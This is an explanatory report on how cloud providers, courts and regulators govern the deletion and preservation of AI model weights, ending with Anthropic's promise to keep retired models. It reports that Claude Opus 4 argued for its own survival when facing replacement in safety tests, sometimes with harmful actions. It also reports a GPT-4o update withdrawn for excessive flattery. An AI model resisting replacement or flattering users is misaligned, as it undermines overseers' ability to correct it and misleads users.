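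Deletion may take longer when a customer leaves Google altogether. The contract allows a recovery period of up to 30 days and then another 180 days, for a total of up to 210. If Google also processes the same data under another agreement that is still running, it can delay deletion until that agreement ends.

Google warns in its general retention policy that outages, bugs and failures can delay deletion. The deletion clause in its cloud contract has no such exception, so a customer in a dispute should rely on the contract.

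### Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft keeps a customer's data for 90 days after a subscription ends so that the customer can retrieve it or renew. For the services its terms cover, it then deletes the data, including cached and backup copies, within another 90 days. A customer who wants faster deletion can ask Microsoft to close the subscription early. Microsoft then deletes all user data three days after an administrator enters a lockout code. This is the shortest period any of the providers offers, but the customer has to give up the whole subscription.

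These limits apply when a subscription ends. They don't cover how long a deleted checkpoint remains in Microsoft's own backups if the laboratory keeps its subscription.

| Event | Latest date for deletion |
|---|---|
| A Google customer deletes data and can no longer recover them | 180 days later |
| A customer's contract with Google ends | 210 days later |
| A customer's subscription with Microsoft ends | 180 days later |
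| A Microsoft customer closes a subscription early | 3 days after entering the lockout code |

AWS's public description of its data centers is mostly about hardware and gives no comparable limit. AWS says it decommissions old drives by methods in NIST's guidelines and keeps every drive under its control until then. After a customer deletes an object, S3 removes the link between the object's name and its data within seconds and then reclaims the space, according to Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage*. Tenable's *Decommission Data and Media Securely*, a retired item from a security checklist, likewise says AWS marks the storage blocks as unallocated and leaves the drives in service.

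The leftover blocks would be hard to exploit. TechTarget's *How Azure AWS Google handle data destruction in the cloud* points out that an attacker without the provider's map of names to drives couldn't identify all the drives that held one customer's data. A stolen drive might contain a fragment of a checkpoint, but the thief would have to find the rest. An insider with the map, or an old copy of it, could find those drives much more easily.

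Infosec Institute tells customers that they are responsible for checking that a deletion worked. It suggests listing the bucket's contents, but an ordinary listing would miss any noncurrent versions.

Google records more than AWS about what happens to each disk. Under its contract, Google erases a retired disk in several steps, has at least two people or systems verify the erasure independently, and logs the result by the disk's serial number. It physically destroys any disk it can't erase. Customers can't use that log to trace a checkpoint because they don't know which disks held the checkpoint's shards.

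### Fine-tuned models

Many companies never handle a model's weights. They pay a provider to fine-tune one of its models, which means training it further on the company's examples, and then use the result through the provider's servers. The provider may store a complete new model or only the changes to the original. If it stores only the changes, deletion removes them and leaves the original model intact.

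At OpenAI, only someone with the Owner role in the customer's organization can delete a fine-tuned model. The response to a deletion request, as shown in OpenAI's *Delete a fine-tuned model*, consists of the model's name, its type and the words "deleted: true", with no date for the removal of the weights or any backups.

The retention table that OpenAI publishes for its developer platform has no row for fine-tuned models. OpenAI promises to remove objects from its Assistants service from its servers 30 days after deletion, but a customer shouldn't assume that this promise covers fine-tuned models. OpenAI keeps training files and records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, even for customers with its "Zero Data Retention" setting. A customer that deletes a model should also delete its training files, because someone could use them to train a similar model.

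Customers who don't delete their fine-tuned OpenAI models will still eventually lose the use of them, because OpenAI shuts them down on the same schedule as their base models. Existing customers also can't start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI defines "shutdown" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through its standard service, not as deletion. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which would be impossible if the weights had been deleted. A customer who wants a fine-tuned model destroyed therefore needs to delete it explicitly rather than wait for the shutdown.

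OpenAI (2026) promises that custom models are "yours alone to use and are not shared with anyone else". This restricts who can use the model but not how long OpenAI may store it. A reply to a customer in the OpenAI forum thread *How long are fine tuned models retained?* said there was no defined retention period.

Microsoft's contractual *Privacy & Security Terms* allow it to treat an inactive "custom model" in its Azure AI Services as an expired subscription. A model is inactive if, for 90 days, it receives no requests or sign-ins, is not changed, and has no current access key. If the usual periods then apply, Microsoft would keep the model for 90 days and delete it within another 90, up to 270 days after its last use.

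The clause lets Microsoft clear out forgotten models but doesn't require it to, so a laboratory that wants its model deleted can't rely on the clause. A laboratory that wants to keep a rarely used model should use it or sign in at least once every 90 days.

Google promises to delete "customer data", which its documentation defines as data that customers or their users provide to Google. This clearly includes a checkpoint that a laboratory uploads. It is less clear whether it includes a model that Google tunes, because the customer provided the examples and Google's software produced the weights. Under the contract, the main agreement or a product's own terms can define customer data differently, so a customer should make sure the definition includes tuned weights.

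Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, can import weights from an S3 bucket. Deleting the imported model from Bedrock doesn't delete the files in the bucket, which need the same treatment as any other checkpoint.

Other companies let customers take the weights, as Thinking Machines does in its *Service Terms of Use*, which allow customers to download their fine-tuned models and run them elsewhere. Those customers can keep a model after the provider withdraws it, but they also have to track and delete their own copies. OpenAI's customers don't receive a copy that they could lose, but they also can't check what OpenAI does with its copy.

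### A laboratory's weights on a partner's servers

A laboratory can also depend on a provider to delete its weights. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Foundry, its AI platform, so OpenAI's weights have to be on Microsoft's servers. The public information about removing those weights is mainly retirement dates.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on its own service on 14 January 2027. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of one GPT-4o release until 31 March, 76 days later. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft stops offering fine-tuning when it retires the base model but runs existing fine-tuned versions for another year. During that year it must keep either the base weights or complete fine-tuned copies, both of which would be valuable to a thief. A retirement date on one company's website is therefore a poor guide to when the last copy of a model will disappear.

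The contracts between laboratories and their cloud partners are mostly private, but OpenAI's standard supplier terms suggest what it might ask for. When a contract ends, or earlier if OpenAI asks in writing, a supplier must return or destroy all of OpenAI's data, including every copy, and certify that it has complied. These terms may not apply to the weights Microsoft hosts, which are presumably covered by a separately negotiated agreement.

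OpenAI similarly requires customers who receive licensed materials to permanently delete them and all copies when the agreement ends, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the clause, *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*. Those materials would include weights only if OpenAI had licensed weights to the customer.

Deletion can depend on several companies. OpenAI says in its Slack app directory listing that it keeps enterprise customers' data in Azure storage. If a fine-tuned model is also stored there, OpenAI deleting it only starts Microsoft's own deletion process, and the customer has no direct contract with Microsoft about that copy.

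### Promises, certificates, audits and inspections

Google's 180-day clause is a promise that has some value as evidence because breaking it would be a breach of contract, but it doesn't show what happened to a particular checkpoint. OpenAI's "deleted: true" response confirms that its system accepted a request about a particular model, but it isn't a signed statement that every copy is gone.

A certificate of deletion, such as the one OpenAI requires from suppliers, can be more specific. It should name the model, list the systems and backups searched, and give the date when the last copy became unrecoverable. Because the statement could turn out to be false, the person signing it has a good reason to search carefully. That person may still not know about every copy, and isn't independent because they work for the provider.

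Audit reports come from outsiders but are less specific. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. Google commits to maintaining the certificate and commissioning a new SOC 2 report every year.

Auditors test samples. If one deletion in 100 failed and an auditor checked 25 at random, the chance of finding no failures would be

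0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%

so a clean report is compatible with a fair number of surviving checkpoints. The auditor might also not have examined the relevant service. Microsoft lists the SOC 2 coverage of its main Azure services, which include storage and the Foundry models it sells, as "Varies" and refers customers to the audit report for details.

Customers may not see the whole report either. OpenAI commits to an annual external audit and to giving customers "summary details" on reasonable request. Companies that use OpenAI through Salesforce can read its SOC 2 report, but they must first accept confidentiality terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page. A laboratory could use such a report to reassure itself but would have difficulty showing it to the public.

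A right to inspect could provide the strongest evidence of deletion, since the customer chooses what to check. Google's contract grants this right only where privacy law requires it. Otherwise, the customer can only read reports that Google's auditor has already written. Privacy law protects personal data, and whether a model's weights contain any is disputed, so a laboratory storing a secret model may have a weaker right to inspect than a shop storing its customers' addresses. Google can also charge for an inspection and reject an auditor it considers unqualified, a competitor or not independent.

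Even a cooperative provider would struggle to show an inspector that none of its drives still held a checkpoint. The inspector could examine the deletion logs, the backup schedule and the records of destroyed encryption keys. Technical proofs of erasure are meant to provide stronger evidence, but none of the contracts described here offers one.

### If the provider breaks its promise

A customer who discovered an undeleted checkpoint could demand its deletion, claim damages or end the contract. Damages would probably be modest, because cloud contracts commonly cap liability at an amount tied to the fees the customer has paid, which may be far less than a stolen model cost to train. OpenAI accepts responsibility for its subcontractors' failures only within the liability limits of the main agreement. Google's *Data Processing Amendment to G Suite and/or Complementary Product Agreement*, an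 older contract for its office software, also refers to a cap on each party's liability, per year or per incident.

The customer would also have to know about the breach, and a laboratory might learn that a copy had survived only after someone had stolen the weights. Compensation would not recover the weights, and the people harmed by a misused model usually have no contract with the provider.

A laboratory can rely less on these promises by encrypting checkpoints before uploading them and keeping the key outside the cloud, as Tenable's old checklist advises. The provider's leftover copies are then useless without the key. This works for stored checkpoints but not for a fine-tuned or hosted model, because the provider's servers have to read the weights to run it.

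## Courts and regulators: orders to keep and orders to delete

A court or regulator can override a laboratory's own deletion schedule. In an American lawsuit, a company may have to keep a model it would otherwise delete, because the model could be evidence. A regulator, or a court in a copyright case, may instead order the company to destroy a model. Both demands could apply to the same checkpoint.

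### When a company has to stop deleting

In US civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence comes from common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions. The duty begins when a company learns of a lawsuit against it, or earlier if it should have known that the material might matter in a future lawsuit. From then on, the company must impose a legal hold, which means suspending any routine deletion that would destroy relevant material.

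Most checkpoints are deleted automatically, so telling staff to stop deleting files is not enough. An engineer also has to change the rotation job on the cluster and the lifecycle rules in each bucket, and copy files out of scratch space before the next purge.

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an influential decision, a federal court in New York said that the duty does not require a company to keep every document or backup tape. The company could generally go on recycling tapes kept only for disaster recovery, unless they held key people's documents that were not available elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could probably keep rotating the rolling checkpoints of a run unrelated to the dispute. A hold that stopped all rotation would force it to keep every checkpoint of the run, which for a model like the K2-Horizon flagship would mean petabytes of storage.

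Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), before acting, a judge must find that the company should have preserved the material, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace what was lost. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as barring the company from using related evidence. The harshest sanctions require a further finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it.

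*Rule 37(e) The New Law of Electronic Spoliation* stresses that these measures apply only if the information "is lost". A forgotten copy of a checkpoint could therefore save a company from sanctions, even though it would defeat an attempt to destroy the model. The rule's drafters also wanted companies to keep less. In their official note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, they explained that courts had set very different standards for sanctions, and that companies had spent too much effort and money on preservation for fear of falling short.

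### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles for its users. Its output logs, which record users' conversations, could provide evidence.

News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times and several other publishers, say the Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 to remind it to preserve the models' outputs. A year later they asked the court to order OpenAI to do so. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to require "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted.

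Wang changed course on 13 May 2025. Her *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep such logs without an order, and that the publishers' figures suggested it was deleting a significant number.

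Wang's second *Order* (2025) denied OpenAI's request for reconsideration three days later. At a hearing that month, she tried to reassure users that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI (2025) then filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified such a broad order. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it permissible to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

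The order lasted just over four months. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, ended OpenAI's duty to set aside newly deleted logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep future logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

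The dispute then moved to what OpenAI had to hand over. *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* describes an earlier order to draw random samples from the segregated logs. The parties later agreed on a separate sample of 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million in anonymized form. He rejected OpenAI's proposal to run its own search of the sample and hand over only selected conversations.

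In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and of continuing to delete logs after the May order. OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. The publishers say it kept deleting logs while the parties were preparing the sample and had to replace more than a million of the selected conversations as a result. A processing error affected another 731,402. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions.

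These are one side's allegations. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied violating the preservation order and asked the court to reject the sanctions. Wang had said at a February hearing that whether and how OpenAI complied with her order was still "an ongoing issue". The case has meanwhile moved on to whether a judge can decide it without a trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026) reported that the first briefs were due on 4 September.

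If the publishers are right about the sample, a rotating set of checkpoints could fail in the same way. A lawyer might identify the checkpoints that matter while an automatic job keeps deleting them. The usual remedy is to copy the selected files, or exempt them from deletion, on the day someone selects them.

OpenAI's reasons for deleting data are also at issue in the case. A group of authors is suing over training datasets that the company deleted. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal messages about those deletions, although OpenAI had argued that the messages were privileged, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. A developer that deletes a checkpoint shortly before or during a dispute will probably face similar questions, which will be easier to answer if it can point to a rule written beforehand.

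### What the court said about the models

The preservation order concerned logs and did not mention model weights. The agreement that ended it covers only the tables of logs that OpenAI set aside. It does not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e), so the end of the order does not permit OpenAI to delete other evidence.

The general duty to preserve evidence probably covers the models. In February 2024 the Times asked for documents showing the extent to which its articles are in OpenAI's training datasets or models. If OpenAI deleted a model named in the case, the newspaper could no longer test whether that model had memorized an article. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't know the weights were relevant. This is an inference from the general rule and the newspaper's requests, and it is weaker for intermediate checkpoints that OpenAI never released.

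In December 2025, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) paused claims by the publisher Ziff Davis over nine models that were not yet part of the combined litigation, including o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Stein reasoned that adding them would require more witnesses and documents and would delay the main copyright questions. Because he did not dismiss the claims, Ziff Davis may still need the models as evidence years later, and a company that treated the pause as a dismissal could delete them too early.

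GPT-4o isn't among the nine. That suggests it was already part of the litigation, although the opinion doesn't list the models that were.

### GPT-4o after its retirement

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the company was already facing lawsuits over the model's alleged harm to users. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, with claims including wrongful death and psychological harm.

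A conversation log records what the model wrote to one person, but not how often it would respond that way or whether a different safety instruction would have prevented it. Experts for either side could investigate those questions by running the conversation through the model many times, so OpenAI might want the weights for its own defense.

Testing a model for a court case would require the version that the user in question spoke to. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly after its release in May 2024, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. A legal hold limited to the final version could miss that version. The hold should also cover the software, hidden instructions and safety filters in use on the relevant dates, because the weights alone don't reproduce the product. It could leave out the optimizer state, which the test wouldn't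 need.

Investigations by public authorities can create similar duties. The 2026 actions by Florida and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, may therefore give companies further reasons to keep models, depending on the products and dates they cover. The consequences can also be more serious than in a private lawsuit, because under US criminal law anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison.

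The order to keep ChatGPT's logs is documented. OpenAI is probably also required to keep GPT-4o's weights, but this is inferred from the lawsuits and the general duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI also has a practical reason to keep the base weights until January 2027, because it has promised to run fine-tuned versions on its developer platform until then, but a lawsuit could last much longer. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to keep the weights of its retired models. Unlike a legal hold, this promise can't be enforced as a rule of evidence at an opposing party's request.

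### The FTC's orders to delete models

The FTC has several times required a company to delete models as well as the data it used to build them. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't keep benefiting from data it obtained or used unlawfully. If it deleted only the data, it could still use what a model had learned from them.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of using customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

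In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models or algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system often misidentified customers. The FTC's 2023 order banned the company from using such systems for surveillance for five years. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Unlike the Everalbum order, it required the company to identify the outside companies that had received the images, instruct them to delete the images and anything derived from them, and ask for written confirmation.

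The FTC has since applied the remedy to other products. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring's staff had reviewed unlawfully. In 2024 it ordered Avast, an antivirus company whose subsidiary sold people's browsing histories, to delete the histories and any algorithms the subsidiary had derived from them.

The FTC's orders required Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid each to confirm their own deletions. FTC staff can demand further sworn reports, inspect records and interview employees, so they could have asked for deletion logs or an inventory of backups. But the orders did not require anyone from outside the companies to search their storage for remaining models.

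A sworn statement still carries more weight than a cloud provider's certificate of deletion because of the threat of punishment. A person who knowingly signs a false sworn statement can face criminal charges, and a company that violates an FTC order can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. These penalties discourage lying and carelessness, but the signer may not know about every copy.

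None of these cases involved a large general-purpose language model. The phrase "in whole or in part" would have sweeping effects if the FTC used it against one. For example, if unlawfully collected data entered the K2-Horizon flagship's training at the start of phase 2, the developer would have to delete every later checkpoint and any average, compressed build or specialist version made from one, because each would count as a model developed in part with those data.

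The phase 1 checkpoints would not be affected. The developer could remove the disputed data and resume from the last of these checkpoints, repeating 240,000 of the 450,000 steps of main training, or about 53%. Without any phase 1 checkpoints, it would have to repeat all 450,000. Saving a milestone checkpoint before adding each new source of data can therefore reduce the training a developer must repeat after a deletion order, but only if its records show which data the model had seen at each step.

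### Destruction under copyright law

Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), a court can order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as part of its final judgment. The order can also cover the articles used to make them, and the law's examples include plates, molds and film negatives.

In its original complaint, the Times asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate Times works. If the court granted the request in full, the order could cover almost every copy of the models in the case, including old checkpoints and compressed builds.

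The newspaper would first have to win, then persuade the judge that destruction was a fair remedy. Under Section 503(b), a court "may" order destruction, so a judge could choose a license fee or damages instead. The newspaper would also need to show that a model is either an infringing copy or an article for making infringing copies. The second argument is similar to a claim against a printing plate, but a plate normally reproduces one work, while a language model mostly produces text that no party to the case owns.

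In the best-known settlement with an AI company, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and the copies it had made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence, but did not require it to destroy any models.

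That outcome followed from a June 2025 ruling in the same case. Judge William Alsup found that training on the books was fair use, and so lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The plaintiffs' remaining claim therefore concerned the stored files. Developers can't infer from the settlement what would happen if a court found the training itself unlawful.

### Do the weights contain copies?

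A rights holder has a much stronger claim to have model weights destroyed if the weights themselves contain copies of protected works. Two European courts, ruling within a week of each other in November 2025, disagreed on whether weights contain such copies.

The High Court in London ruled first, in a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, had brought against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she rejected the claim because she found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce any of Getty's images and never had.

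GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in the Regional Court in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. It had used simple prompts to get ChatGPT to produce the lyrics in largely recognizable form. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the weights. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, did not cover memorization. The judgment was open to appeal.

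The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics, while the model in the English case, on the findings before the judge, stored no images. A court that followed Munich's reasoning would still need proof that a particular checkpoint had memorized a particular work.

That could make checkpoints from the same run legally different. A language model tends to memorize text that appears many times in its training data, so an early checkpoint might be unable to reproduce lyrics that the finished model can. A developer could use the early checkpoint to argue for keeping part of the run. But German law lets rights holders demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate, and proof that the developer has a clean earlier checkpoint might also make the demand seem more reasonable, since the developer would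 not have to start from scratch.

In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, said that these regulators could also order a developer to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed personal data.

### One checkpoint under both orders

The Times case has already produced a conflict of this kind over logs. OpenAI had told users it would delete certain conversations, and it said privacy laws required it to honor deletion requests. The court ordered it to keep those conversations anyway. OpenAI had to store them separately from its ordinary data, and the later agreement released most of the European logs from the hold.

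Segregating a checkpoint would not delete it, just as segregating the logs did not delete them. Under conflicting orders, a laboratory can usually do no more than remove every copy except one and make that copy very hard to use. It should not decide on its own that this is enough. It needs to tell both authorities about the conflict before the deletion deadline and ask at least one to change its order.

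Some deletion orders already make an exception for data that a company is legally required to keep. The FTC's 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, let it keep customer data that the rules of evidence required it to preserve. Drizly had to explain what it was keeping and which legal duty applied, and confirm the deletion within 30 days after that duty ended. The order concerned personal data, but similar wording would work for a model.

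Suppose a laboratory has four recoverable copies of a checkpoint. A publisher sues over memorized articles, and the laboratory places the checkpoint under a legal hold. Three months later, in an unrelated case, a regulator gives the laboratory 90 days to delete the same model because it was trained on children's data.

| Date | What happens | Laboratory's copies | Sealed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
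| 2 March 2026 | The publisher sues, and the hold begins | 4 | 0 |
| 1 June 2026 | The regulator orders deletion by 30 August | 4 | 0 |
| 12 June 2026 | The laboratory reports the conflict to the court and the regulator | 4 | 0 |
| 20 July 2026 | Both approve one sealed copy | 4 | 0 |
| 24 July 2026 | A custodian receives and checks the copy | 4 | 1 |
| 30 August 2026 | The laboratory finishes deleting its own copies | 0 | 1 |
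| 14 May 2028 | The lawsuit ends, including any appeals | 0 | 1 |
| 13 June 2028 | The custodian confirms that the sealed copy is destroyed | 0 | 0 |

The custodian should check the sealed copy before the laboratory deletes its own copies, because a corrupted file could otherwise leave the laboratory with no evidence. The laboratory should record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes) of every file, and both sides should keep a copy of the list. The custodian should also load the model and confirm that it runs before anyone deletes the originals.

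The laboratory would then encrypt the copy, and someone who doesn't control the storage would hold the key. A court-appointed expert could hold it, or the two sides could each hold part. The publisher's experts would need permission to run tests, and they could take away the model's answers but not its weights. The laboratory's researchers would have no access, because the regulator wants to stop the laboratory from benefiting from the model.

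US copyright law offers a basis for such an arrangement. Section 503(a) lets a court impound allegedly infringing copies during a lawsuit, on any terms it considers reasonable. In a copyright case like the publisher's, a judge could therefore take control of the weights without deciding whether to destroy them.

The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) already sets similar restrictions in the Times litigation. It lets the plaintiffs examine Microsoft's training data in a secure room, on a secured laptop with no access to unauthorized computers. Inspecting a large model would take more equipment. The flagship's 16-bit weights would fill the memory of at least ten 80 GB processors, and running the model would take more. A custodian without that hardware would have to rent it or work inside the laboratory's own data center.

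OpenAI set up a similar "sandbox" for its training data in San Francisco. The publishers say OpenAI shut down searches they had started and refused to install some of their software. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results on one of the machines. To guard against such problems, a sealed checkpoint should be held by a neutral custodian rather than one of the parties, with an unalterable log of who opened it, and experts should save their test results somewhere else.

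The parties could avoid long-term custody by testing the model immediately. Each side would submit its prompts, a neutral expert would run them and record the answers, and both sides would agree in writing not to seek sanctions when the laboratory deletes the model. The laboratory could then delete the last copy within weeks, which would be safer. But the publisher could not run any tests it thought of later, so it might reasonably refuse, especially if other publishers were preparing lawsuits over the same model.

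Sealed custody creates a security risk that a judge might overlook. Until June 2028, a recoverable copy would exist outside the laboratory's security system. A thief who obtained both the file and the key would have the full model, and a small firm that stores evidence for courts may be easier to break into than the laboratory. If the model were dangerous enough, it might be better to keep the sealed copy in the laboratory's most secure facility and have someone else hold the key.

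## Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has voluntarily promised to keep weights for much longer than a legal hold, which ends with the dispute that caused it. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, covers every model the company has released to the public and every model it puts to "significant internal use" from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

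### What the promise covers and why Anthropic made it

When Anthropic retires a model, it stops accepting requests for that model, usually to free computing capacity for a newer one. Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights. Some users prefer an old model to its successor, researchers want to compare old models with new ones, and some Claude models have misbehaved in safety tests to avoid being replaced. The fourth reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

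The misbehavior occurred in fictional scenarios. Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred to do this ethically, and took harmful actions only when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement is less threatening to them. Anthropic reports no test of this in the announcement, though researchers could easily test it by running the same scenarios with and without a paragraph about the promise.

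Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to store the record with the weights. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic acted on both requests but does not commit to acting on such preferences in general.

The announcement doesn't say where Anthropic stores the weights, how many copies it keeps or who can read them. It makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous or for a court order to destroy one, though such an order would override a voluntary promise.

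Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations* lists 19 model versions that the company had retired by August 2026. Anthropic had retired twelve of them before it made the promise. The promise's wording covers those twelve, but Anthropic didn't confirm in the announcement that it still had all their weights.

### Claude Opus 3 and the other developers

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, from February 2026, announced that paying subscribers could still use the model on its website and that developers could apply for access. In its retirement interview, the model had expressed an interest in sharing its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before posting them but do not edit them.

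Anthropic kept Opus 3 publicly available after retirement because many users and researchers were fond of it, but did not commit to doing the same for other models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, retirement normally ends public access, and the company keeps the weights internally. Anthropic has since retired six more models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. It hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

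OpenAI's best-known statement about old weights is less formal, a remark about one model rather than a policy. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

Retirement calendars don't show whether developers keep the weights of other models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists dozens of dates from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but they are all dates when access ends. From 1 December 2026, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, so customers' programs will keep working after the old model is retired.

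### Keeping weights, keeping access and keeping checkpoints

People who argue about "preserving models" often mean different things. For a model the size of the K2-Horizon flagship, the costs differ greatly.

| What the developer keeps | What it needs | Does Anthropic's promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The final weights | 758 GB, which fits on one hard drive | Yes |
| A model that people can use | At least ten 80 GB processors, plus engineers to maintain the software | No, though Opus 3 remains available |
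| The weights of 90 milestone checkpoints | 68 TB | No, unless one had significant internal use |

Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, broke this cost into two parts. He said that engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and that the company has to either leave processors idle between occasional requests or make users wait while the model loads. He didn't know the amounts involved, but thought Anthropic should keep its major models available even if access became slower and more expensive.

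Anima Labs, a small research group that studies how models respond to retirement, disputes the cost of keeping models available. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) points out that customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can pay in advance for dedicated capacity, which Amazon could start from a stored image of the model with little work for Anthropic. It adds that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in high demand when Anthropic retired it. These arguments weaken the case for ending access to popular models, but not to models that hardly anyone uses.

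Continued access also affects security, because Anthropic can't lock away the only copy of Opus 3 while subscribers are using it. As with OpenAI's models at Microsoft, a Claude model that Anthropic has retired may also still be running at Amazon or Google, which set their own retirement dates.

Even Anima Labs doesn't ask developers to keep every checkpoint. Tessera and Janus argue that most checkpoints continue into the next one, so overwriting them doesn't end anything. An abandoned branch does end, but it has had little contact with the outside world, while a released model has users, communities and work that depend on it. By that reasoning, a developer can delete its rolling checkpoints and still preserve every model that mattered to anyone outside the company.

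Internal models are harder to classify. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, examined an early version of one Anthropic model. According to Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than the one the company released. If Anthropic's staff used the early version heavily, the promise requires the company to keep it too, although it may be more dangerous than the released model. Outsiders can't tell whether the promise applies, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't define "significant" internal use.

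Someone who wants to run a retired model in 20 years will need its architecture and the software that ran it as well as its weights, and possibly an emulator for the original hardware. Storing all of this together makes sense for a historian, but anyone who stole the archive would then have the architecture too, which RAND lists among the things a thief needs besides the weights.

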